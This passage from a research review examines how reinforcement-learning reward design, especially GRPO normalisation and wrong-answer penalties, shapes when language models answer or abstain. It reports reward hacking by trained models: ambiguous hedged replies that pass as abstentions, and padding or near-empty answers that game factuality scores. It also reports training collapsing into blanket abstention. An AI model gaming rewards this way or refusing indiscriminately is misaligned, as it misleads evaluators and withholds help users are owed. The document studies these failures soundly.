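These cancellations can override the answer threshold the developer chose. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to each of ten questions. It abstains in half of its samples, and whenever it answers a given question it gives the same answer, which is right for eight of the questions and wrong for two. With L = 9 the threshold is 90%, so the model should learn to abstain.

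In GRPO, answering has an advantage of +1 on the eight questions and −1 on the other two, for an average of +0.6, so the model learns to answer. If the algorithm subtracts only the mean, the advantages are +0.5 and −4.5, which average −0.5, and the model learns to abstain as intended. For questions like these, GRPO favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure, whatever positive value L has. GRPO can also teach a model to abstain when it should answer, as it does when L = 0.1 and the model is 30% sure.

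The outcome is better when a model's answers to a question vary and each attempt has its own chance of being right. In a very large group, σ is then nearly constant, so dividing by it changes only the size of the step and leaves the intended threshold unchanged. In small groups, the threshold stays close to 50%. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. This puts the threshold at exactly 50%. With three answers, L = 9 and a model that abstains half the time, the threshold rises to about 55%.

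A policy trained this way should behave much the same whatever confidence target is in its prompt. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern in their preliminary experiment with random targets, although it could have other causes.

The division also discards preference strength. Suppose a reward model has correctly learned that fixing a dangerous medical error is worth 100 points and fixing a typo 0.1. If half the answers in each group contain the fault, GRPO gives the better answers an advantage of +1 on both prompts. Because GRPO removes a constant and a multiplier for each prompt, the normalised rewards no longer show which fault matters more. A developer could pay for thousands of cardinal judgements and, at this step, lose most of the information they add.

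### A test with stated probabilities

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested the effect of the division on its own. They trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no events and rewarded them with the logarithmic score, which is highest on average when the model states the true probability. In an artificial task with 20 categories of question, the model trained with GRPO gave the lowest available probability for categories with a true rate below 50% and the highest for those above it. Removing only the division reduced calibration error from 0.239 to 0.002.

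They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy at a 50% cut-off hardly changed (67% and 68%), so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem.

They explain that the number GRPO divides by, σ, depends on whether the event happens. Suppose the sampled predictions cluster around q. If the event happens, raising a prediction slightly improves its score at a rate of 1/q, but σ is also proportional to 1/q, so the two cancel. If it does not happen, raising the prediction lowers the score at a rate of 1/(1 − q), which cancels in the same way. This leaves a push upwards with probability p and an equal push downwards with probability 1 − p, or 2p − 1 on average. If the event is more likely than not, the prediction therefore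 keeps climbing, however high it already is, because the division has removed the logarithmic score's severe penalty for a confident mistake.

This matters for any method that rewards stated confidence. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* reports that removing the division raised its main score by 0.06 on average for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

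### Removing or replacing the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), the best-known variant that does not divide by σ. They show that subtracting the mean leaves the direction of the average update correct, but dividing by σ gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by the length of the answer. That division weakens penalties too, because each word of a 100-word fabrication receives a tenth of the penalty that each word of a 10-word one does.

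Their experiments used mathematics problems with rewards of 0 and 1, and Dr. GRPO mainly made wrong answers shorter. They changed both divisions at once, so the results don't show the effect of σ alone. With only two reward levels, there were also no differences in penalty size to lose. On similar data, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that Dr. GRPO beat the standard version by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, no more than the difference between the runs themselves.

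*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by σ helped when the rewards were dense and noisy, as scores from Bradley-Terry reward models are, and made little difference on mathematics. If eight answers are almost equally good, most of the variation in their scores is noise, and dividing by a tiny σ makes that noise as large as a real difference in quality would be.

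Subtracting only the mean also has drawbacks. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correctness and a reward of 0 or 1 for following the required format. Averaged over five runs, the model trained with standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time. Without division by the standard deviation, it never did, although tool-calling accuracy was nearly the same. They attribute this to unstable training. The correctness reward may also have outweighed the smaller format reward, and a heavy penalty for wrong answers could outweigh other rewards in the same way.

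GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the whole batch. It reached 81% on format and higher accuracy than either alternative. The developer's weights are applied after the group normalisation, so it does not remove them. If a ternary reward is split into a reward for being right and a penalty of weight L for being wrong, the threshold in the ten-question example returns to L/(1 + L). This threshold is a calculation, not an experimental result, because the GDPO experiments covered tool use, mathematics and programming and did not include abstention.

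Another option is to subtract each group's mean but divide by one number for the whole batch. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this when training models to answer questions about very large photographs, because a separate scale for each group would cancel a weight that the method depends on. A shared scale changes the length of the step but preserves the ratios between advantages, so it would also preserve L.

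The theoretical worst case doesn't always occur. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) rewards a recommendation by the share of people who named the item, and proves that GRPO can give an item with one vote out of 40 the same advantage as an item with all 40. One 3-billion-parameter model diverged in training, but a 2-billion-parameter model with a control on answer length trained normally, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards helped it.

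### Abstention collapse

The clearest reported failure of a ternary reward is in *KARL*, by Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, with L = 1. Early in training, abstentions rose quickly and correct answers fell. With 64 questions per batch, the Llama model soon abstained on everything. All responses within each group then received the same reward, so training stopped changing the model.

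To find the cause, they sampled eight answers per question before training and excluded the groups that would provide no training signal about abstaining. Most of the remaining groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining always has a positive advantage, so the policy learns to abstain before it has had much chance to find correct answers.

KARL, their remedy, makes the reward depend on the group. If at least one of the eight answers is correct, correct answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. For the first half of training, half of the questions instead use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group containing only errors and abstentions has no effect on training. The second half uses the KARL reward for all questions.

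The table gives results on Natural Questions. The last column is the ternary score at L = 1, per 100 questions.

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, correctness reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Llama, ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
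| Qwen, prompt only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, correctness reward | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

The ternary models here did not abstain on every question, so total abstention depends on settings such as the batch size. KARL cut the Llama model's errors from 55.3% to 16.7% and slightly increased its correct answers. On biomedical questions it had not trained on, the Llama model got 57.7% right and 9.5% wrong with KARL, compared with 39.0% right and 4.0% wrong with the ternary reward.

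Whether KARL is better than the ternary reward depends on the cost of an error. For Llama on Natural Questions it scores higher only while L is below 1.5, and for Qwen the ternary model is already ahead at L = 1. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first in both cases with a reliability measure,

(1 − U)(1 − F) + U · T,

where T, U and F are the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Turning a few wrong answers into abstentions changes this measure in proportion to 1 − 2U. Once a model abstains more than half the time, replacing an error with "I don't know" therefore lowers its score, which counts heavily against the ternary Qwen model.

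KARL also weakens the penalty's deterrent effect, because it penalises a fabrication no more than an honest abstention when the group of attempts includes a correct answer. If a model is right in 10% of its attempts at a question, 57% of groups of eight attempts will include a correct one. This weaker deterrent is part of how the method avoids over-caution.

Two ablations show that the order of training matters. When training used the KARL reward from the start, the Llama model abstained on 50.0% of questions and answered only 36.0% correctly. When the first stage used the correctness reward for every question, the model stopped abstaining. It never resumed because training had no abstentions left to reinforce, a problem Goldberg had warned of in 2023.

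Abstentions are hard to count. When a language model judged all three outcomes, the policies learned to write ambiguous replies that could pass as either an answer or an admission of doubt. The team therefore counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention during evaluation. In one such reply, the ternary model predicted that a chicken population would grow, then added that it didn't know the exact outcome. Some of the ternary model's apparent caution may therefore be hedged guessing.

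### Reweighting abstentions after normalisation

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the ternary reward but adjust the advantage of abstaining for each question. Their method, trajectory-informed advantage reweighting (TIAR), adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the attempts in a group. This raises the advantage of abstaining when most attempts fail and lowers it when most succeed.

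TIAR adjusts the advantage after normalisation because adding the same amount to the reward would also change the group's mean and standard deviation. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, GRPO's advantages at L = 1 are 2.12 for the correct answer, −0.71 for each wrong answer and 0.71 for each abstention. Since p̂ is 1/6, TIAR raises the advantage of abstaining by 0.67 to 1.37 and leaves the others alone. Adding the 0.67 to the reward instead would lower the correct answer's advantage to 1.54. When Pan and colleagues tried that version, accuracy fell by 0.76 points and their abstention score rose by only 0.15.

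They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, which checks whether models decline questions that have no good answer. They measured F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified. TIAR beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would give. Across both models, TIAR won outright in only three of twelve comparisons and tied in two, although the paper claims the best score in five of six categories.

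Each result comes from a single training run. In the test of adjustment strength, accuracy on one dataset of questions about current facts was 54% with no adjustment, 37% at a strength of 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. A real effect of the adjustment would be unlikely to lower accuracy only at 0.3, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs.

TIAR and KARL also have opposite effects. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, TIAR raises the advantage of abstaining from 1.73 to 2.73, which strengthens the pressure to abstain that Gao and colleagues blame for collapse. Pan and colleagues report no collapse, but they trained for only 20 steps.

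### Is the penalty or the algorithm at fault?

The division by σ cannot fully explain KARL's collapse, because at L = 1 the intended threshold is already 50%. The penalty was also too heavy for the Llama model's starting accuracy. Before training, the model was right in 41% of its attempts, so answering everything would have earned it about −18 points per 100 questions, while abstaining on everything would have earned 0. Until a policy can distinguish questions it will answer correctly from those it won't, abstaining indiscriminately raises its average reward.

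A developer could respond by starting with a lighter penalty. At L = 0.5, the same model would earn about 12 points by answering everything, and training would no longer push it towards abstaining on average. GRPO largely prevents this from working. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages are the same at L = 0.01 as at L = 1, so only removing the penalty entirely relieves the pressure to abstain. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI agents, where a minor extra reward can dominate the advantages in groups in which every attempt fails. GRPO also rewards a correct answer no more than an abstention when the rest of the group is wrong. Two correct answers among six wrong ones each have an advantage of 1.73, and so would two abstentions. Subtracting only the mean would give each correct answer 1.50 and each abstention 0.75 at L = 1.

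Once a model has collapsed, changing the normalisation would not bring it back. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) shows that the reward's push and the KL penalty's pull towards the original model shrink together. If a is the probability of abstaining, both are proportional to a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25 at a = 50% to 0.001 at a = 99.9%. The KL penalty's pull is therefore weakest after a collapse, when developers most need it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero. After a complete collapse, DAPO would have no groups left.

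Neither KARL nor TIAR includes a run without the division, and both use a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. A direct test would be to train one model at several values of L, with and without the division, and measure the confidence at which it starts to answer. If that confidence rises with L only when the division is absent, then the division cancelled the heavier penalties in GRPO experiments that found no benefit from them.

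## Experiments with penalties on short factual questions

Instead of training a model with a penalty for wrong answers, a developer could state the penalty in the prompt and let the model decide when to answer, as Kalai and his co-authors propose for tests. If that worked well, there would be little reason to train on a ternary reward.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

*Honesty over Accuracy* tested this on 11 leading models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt allowed "I don't know", stated the ternary reward with L set to 1, 5, 25 or 100, and told the model to maximise its expected reward. A control prompt stated no penalty. The questions were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

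With a penalty of L = 100 for each wrong answer, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds 99%. On MedQA, no model abstained in about 70,000 replies, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. A model with a 6% error rate would score −56 per 100 questions at L = 25 and −506 at L = 100, while declining every question would score 0. On GSM8K, abstention stayed near zero at every penalty. On GPQA, the hardest set, models abstained somewhat more as the penalty rose. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of questions with no stated penalty and 21% at L = 100, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 2% to 11%.

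A flat abstention rate does not prove that the models ignored the penalty. If a model had 99.9% confidence in every answer, even mistakenly, it would be right to keep answering. One transcript with L = 5 suggests another explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 noted that the problem was ambiguous and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested these explanations more systematically on 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), using short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Moon used Kalai and his co-authors' wording, in which a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, so the answer threshold is t. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions on which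 the models abstained.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line of formatting advice raised abstention by 71 percentage points at t = 75%, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered abstention in both formats. An evaluator who tested only the format with the added line at 90% might conclude from the 92% abstention rate that the models were following the rule. A model with fixed beliefs that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%. Without the added line, the models violated this principle on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst version did so on 40%.

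Moon then gave the model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain, so the model no longer had to estimate its own confidence. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Overconfidence therefore can't be the whole explanation, since these models barely used the threshold even when given the probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this test. On ordinary questions, though, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

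Stronger models may do better. According to Moon, four frontier models that Kalai and his co-authors tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored lower than a model that always abstains.

### A ternary reward with and without documents

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, put the penalty into training instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The models answered from memory in one version and with retrieved documents in the other. A language model graded the answers. The binary reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The ternary reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so L was 1.

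When Llama was given documents, its wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% before training to 39.5% with the binary reward and 19.4% with the ternary reward. Its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 60.3% with the binary reward and 56.6% with the ternary. The ternary reward led to 3.7 points fewer correct answers than the binary reward, but 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. Abstentions fell from 7.7% to almost zero with the binary reward and rose to 24.0% with the ternary.

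The experiment also provides some evidence for Schulman's claim that imitation teaches models to make things up. When the team tuned Llama to reproduce reference answers from memory, its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, averaged over the four sets, and its correct answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. If the model learned to answer whether or not it knew, that would explain the rise in wrong answers but not the drop in correct ones. Correct answers may have dropped because the model stopped reasoning before it answered. On GSM8K, the same kind of tuning cut accuracy from 83.0% to 16.3%.

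Supervised tuning can also teach a model to abstain. One of the baselines, R-Tuning, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" wherever the model had failed in all 256 attempts at a question. Answering from memory, the Qwen model tuned this way got 9.8% right and 11.3% wrong, compared with 18.6% right and 12.9% wrong under the ternary reward. R-Tuning tests the model's knowledge only once, before training, while reinforcement learning keeps testing it as the model changes.

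Training on preference pairs with DPO worked less well than the ternary reward. When Llama was given documents, its error rate on CRAG was 43.7% after one round of DPO and 29.5% after the best of four successive rounds, each with fresh pairs. This comparison does not isolate the effect of preference strength, because the model trained with the ternary reward also had the advantage of learning from new answers throughout.

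### Changing the size of the penalty

Schulman argued for a heavier penalty, and testing that requires runs with different values of L.

Wei and colleagues always gave a wrong answer a reward of −1 but varied the reward for abstaining. Since only the relative spacing of the three rewards matters, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 are equivalent to wrong-answer penalties of 1/3, 1 and 3 on a scale where a correct answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0. The table gives Llama's results on CRAG with documents. Scores are per 100 questions.

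| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent L | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The team concluded that a neutral reward for abstaining gives the best balance. But they scored all three models at L = 1, which favours the model trained at L = 1. The model trained with the harsher reward is better for a user if an error does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

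*Honesty over Accuracy* comes closest to a controlled test. Its method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate copy of a model at each penalty, keeping the data and nearly all other settings the same. The experiments used Dr. GRPO, a training algorithm that preserves the size of the penalty because it does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics (the MATH dataset) and Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions.

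In both cases, abstention rose with every increase in the penalty L. On the medical questions it was 0%, 46%, 79%, 93% and nearly 100% at penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. On mathematics it was 0%, 6%, 8%, 13% and 34%. The penalties had a much smaller effect on mathematics because the mathematics model was right 88% of the time without a penalty, compared with 50% for the medical model.

When the scoring penalized errors heavily, copies trained with heavier penalties did better. On mathematics scored at L = 10, the copy trained without a penalty got −20 points per 100 questions, the copy trained at L = 1 got 23, and the copy trained at L = 10 got 39. Smaller differences in the training penalty mattered less. When scored at L = 5, the copy trained at L = 2 was one point ahead of the copy trained at L = 5, a gap that another training run could easily reverse.

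As the size of the penalty changed, the prompts for both subjects also changed because they stated it, and the extra penalty for a badly formatted reply grew with L. The wording probably had little effect, because raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 before penalty training lowered the medical model's abstention rate only from 6.6% to 5.9%. Another weakness is that the team chose the mathematics checkpoints by their scores on the same problems it used to report results.

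A separate model for each penalty is inconvenient, so the team also trained one model with a penalty that varied from prompt to prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. Wu and colleagues saw a similar failure with random targets, but GRPO's division can't be the cause here. The researchers' explanation is that the model partly learns the best response to the average penalty. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the varying ones, did slightly better than the model trained with varying penalties.

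Penalties can also be too heavy to learn from. On logic puzzles, a copy trained at L = 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. At L = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles reached 97% around step 80 of training, then fell to about 10% by step 300. A model that has almost stopped answering can therefore still recover.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining in GRPO while keeping the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows how often two small models abstained on MedMCQA after training.

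| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent L | Answer threshold | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

GRPO weakens differences in penalty size but evidently did not remove them here. One likely reason is that multiple-choice questions often produce groups that mix correct, wrong and abstaining replies, and in these groups L still affects the advantages. The jump in Granite's abstention is expected of a model that is right about half the time and cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Such a model gets the most reward by answering everything until the threshold passes its overall accuracy, and by abstaining on everything after that. Qwen, which was right more often, changed gradually. The test set had only about 100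 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but a rise from 7% to 78% is too large to be chance.

### Training the policy or filtering its answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and withhold its doubtful answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with penalty-based training, using Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. Some versions were trained by reinforcement learning with penalties that matched thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and the test used thresholds of 65% and 85%.

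For the simplest filter, the team asked the original model whether its own answer was true. They used 500 questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability that the answer was correct, and withheld any answer whose probability was below the threshold. They also trained a second copy of the model, the selector, on 8,000 graded examples to predict whether an answer was correct.

Scores in the table are averages over the two thresholds and, for trained models, over three runs. At threshold t, a correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention earned 0. The last column shows the score on NQ-Open, a separate set of questions not used in training.

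| Method | Correct | Wrong | Score per 100 on TriviaQA | Score per 100 on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 45.3% | 34.1% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty matches the stated threshold | 21.5% | 6.1% | 0.9 | −2.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty fixed at L = 3 | 31.9% | 14.4% | −2.7 | −7.7 |
| Filter on the original model's confidence | 15.6% | 4.6% | 2.4 | −3.1 |
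| Trained selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 4.2 | −1.2 |

On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning scored far above the prompt but below the simple filter, which used the original model's confidence. The selector, a separate model trained to judge answers, let through as few errors as the filter and 11 points more correct answers, and it beat the filter in all three runs.

The comparison is unfair to reinforcement learning because each of those runs used only 504 questions and limited answers to 32 tokens, or word pieces, without prior reasoning. Results also varied widely between runs. Matching the penalty to the stated threshold gave an average advantage of 3.6 points, but the 99% interval ran from −2.2 to 8.4, so there may be no real advantage.

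*Honesty over Accuracy* found the reverse on competition mathematics when it compared Reinforced Hesitation with a filter on the confidence stated by a model trained with RLCR. The two were close at L = 1. At L = 10 they had similar error rates (2.8% and 2.6%), but Reinforced Hesitation got 62.9% of the problems right and the filter only 42.7%. That filter used the stated confidences without adjusting them on separate data. In Terven and colleagues' experiment, this adjustment raised the simple filter's score from −7.5 to 2.4, so the filter on mathematics may have done better with it.

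### Fewer errors by answering less

The table shows the main results. "Prompt only" means the model before training, with permission to abstain, and "no penalty" means the same model trained at L = 0.

| Source and test | Base model | L in training | Compared with | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, CRAG with documents | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | Prompt only | 48.8 → 56.6% | 7.7 → 24.0% | 43.5 → 19.4% |
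| The same, four sets from memory | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | Prompt only | 32.1 → 31.0% | 14.8 → 48.5% | 53.1 → 20.5% |
| The same, four sets from memory | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | Prompt only | 22.7 → 18.6% | 15.9 → 68.5% | 61.4 → 12.9% |
| *Honesty over Accuracy*, MATH | Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | No penalty | 88.5 → 87.6% | 0.1 → 6.1% | 11.4 → 6.3% |
| The same | Qwen3.5-4B | 10 | No penalty | 88.5 → 62.9% | 0.1 → 34.4% | 11.4 → 2.8% |
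| The same, MedMCQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | No penalty | 50.1 → 31.9% | 0.0 → 46.2% | 49.9 → 21.9% |
| The same | Qwen3-1.7B | 5 | No penalty | 50.1 → 6.3% | 0.0 → 92.8% | 49.9 → 0.9% |
| Jha and colleagues, MedMCQA | Granite-3.3-2B | 1 | Prompt only | 44.8 → 15.0% | 6.6 → 78.0% | 48.6 → 6.0% |
| The same | Qwen3-4B | 1.86 | Prompt only | 65.4 → 48.0% | 7.3 → 41.0% | 27.3 → 10.3% |
| The same, MATH | Granite-3.3-2B | 0.6 | Prompt only | 46.0 → 66.0% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 54.0 → 34.0% |
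| Terven and colleagues, TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 1.5, 3 and 9 | Prompt only | 45.3 → 21.5% | 20.6 → 72.4% | 34.1 → 6.1% |

The rates of correct answers, abstentions and errors add up to 100%, so any fall in errors must equal the combined rise in the other two. For Llama with documents, errors fell by 24.1 points, while correct answers rose by 7.8 and abstentions by 16.3. Without documents, correct answers fell slightly, so the whole fall in errors came from more abstentions. The ternary reward seems to have helped the model use the documents it was given, but it did not help it recall more facts.

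On MATH, by contrast, Granite's errors fell by 20 points entirely because it solved more problems. The model almost never abstained before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to strengthen, and it never abstained afterwards. The pattern was similar on CRAG questions that ask for a comparison, such as which of two things is larger. With the ternary reward, errors on these questions fell by 23.3 points and correct answers rose by 19.4.

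Answering fewer questions is still useful if the model declines the ones it would have got wrong. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested this by giving the declined questions to the copy trained without a penalty. On mathematics, that copy solved 33.6% of the problems declined at L = 1, compared with 88.5% of all problems. On MedMCQA, it answered 37.6% of the declined questions correctly, compared with 50.1% overall. The mathematics model was therefore much better at identifying the questions it was likely to get wrong. This may be because a failed derivation can leave visible signs of error that a misremembered fact does not. But the medical model was less than half the size, which may account for some of the gap.

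Readers cannot see these differences when a paper reports only one composite score. Wei and colleagues' main measure, which they call truthfulness, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the ternary reward at L = 1. Suppose a model starts with 30 correct and 70 wrong answers out of 100. The table shows three ways these results could change.

| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness |
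|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 0 | 70 | −40 |
| Learns more facts | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Declines many questions it would get wrong | 28 | 44 | 28 | 0 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

All three changes raise truthfulness by 40 points, but one makes the model more knowledgeable, one makes it more cautious and one makes it useless. Declining questions at random would also raise the score of any model that is wrong more often than right. In the real data, Llama's truthfulness when answering MuSiQue questions from memory rose from −54.2 to −7.7, while its correct answers fell from 10.5% to 8.2%. A model that declined every question would have scored 0.

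The truthfulness score can also stay almost the same when a model's answers change a lot. Training Qwen3-4B at L = 1.86 cut its errors on MedMCQA by 17 points and its correct answers by about as many, but its truthfulness score only went from 38.1 to 37.7.

### Grading, transfer and model size

Penalties make grading mistakes more harmful. Exact matching, a common automatic check, accepts an answer only if it matches a listed reference after minor clean-up. Terven and colleagues had one person review 150 responses with help from ChatGPT, and 40 that exact matching had marked wrong were correct. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of cases, so it does not give the overall error rate. Correcting those labels hardly changed the selector's advantage.

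In training, such mistakes raise the answer threshold. If the checker rejects a share e of correct answers, an answer that is right with probability p earns the reward only with probability p(1 − e), so answering pays only when

p > t/(1 − e).

If a penalty is meant to make a model answer only when it is at least 75% sure, but the checker rejects a fifth of correct answers, the model earns the most reward by answering only when it is at least 94% sure. If the checker rejects more than a quarter, the model does best by never answering. Wei and colleagues saw a similar result when they replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a rule-based check. The trained model abstained on 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. A developer could mistake this abstention for an effect of the penalty rather than of the checker.

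Caution learned on one kind of question carries over unevenly to others. After a model was trained on CRAG with the ternary reward, its errors on GSM8K fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its correct answers rose slightly. The medical model trained at L = 1 answered 54% of the short questions in MedMCQA but 76% of the longer case descriptions in MedQA, although a slightly smaller share of its answers on MedQA were correct. On NQ-Open, every method that Terven and colleagues tested scored lower than always abstaining, including the selector that had done best on TriviaQA.

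Small changes in wording can also undo the training. Moon tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on example decisions for thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, which was not in the training examples, the model answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%. Moon used supervised tuning, and none of the reinforcement learning studies reports the same check.

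Most of the trained models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also trained the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which made fewer errors before training. When it was given documents, training reduced its errors on CRAG from 26.4% to 17.3%, while its correct answers fell from 58.5% to 57.9% and its abstentions rose by nearly 10 points. GPT-5 got 67.0% of the same questions right and 24.7% wrong. Its truthfulness score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 42.3, compared with 40.6 for the trained Llama model. However, the Llama model scores higher if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.2 times the reward for a correct answer.

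## Experiments on long answers, where finer rewards do not always win

A checker can mark the answer to a short factual question right or wrong, but a biography may contain 30 claims, some true and some false. To reward the biography's accuracy, someone has to split it into claims, check each one and decide how to combine the results.

Errors enter at every step of VeriScore, a widely used automatic method. One language model extracts the claims, a web search gathers evidence on each, and another model decides whether the evidence supports it. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Checking biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points. Two of the researchers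 also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it often counts a true claim as false because the search found no evidence for it.

### Three ways to score two answers

Suppose a model writes two answers to the same prompt. The long one makes 18 true claims and 2 false ones, and the short one makes 5 true claims and no false ones.

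| Scoring rule | Long answer | Short answer | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 0.90 | 1.00 | Short |
| True claims, minus 1 per false claim | 16 | 5 | Long |
| True claims, minus 10 per false claim | −2 | 5 | Short |
| All or nothing: 1 if no claim is false, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | Short |

With a penalty of c per false claim, the long answer scores 18 − 2c, so it wins whenever c is below 6.5.

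A model can exploit each of these rules. It can raise its share of true claims by saying very little. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, a model whose training favoured one-word answers wrote biographies with an average of 0.4 supported claims, yet had the highest share of supported claims of the six models. A model can also raise its share by adding trivial truths. Adding 20 of them to the long answer raises its share from 90% to 95%.

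Counting true claims rewards padding even more directly. With a penalty of 6 per fabrication, those 20 trivial truths would offset three fabrications. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a similar failure. The model earned 1 point for each sentence of reasoning that was faithful to a source text and lost 1 point for each that was not, and it learned to write correct sentences that added no information.

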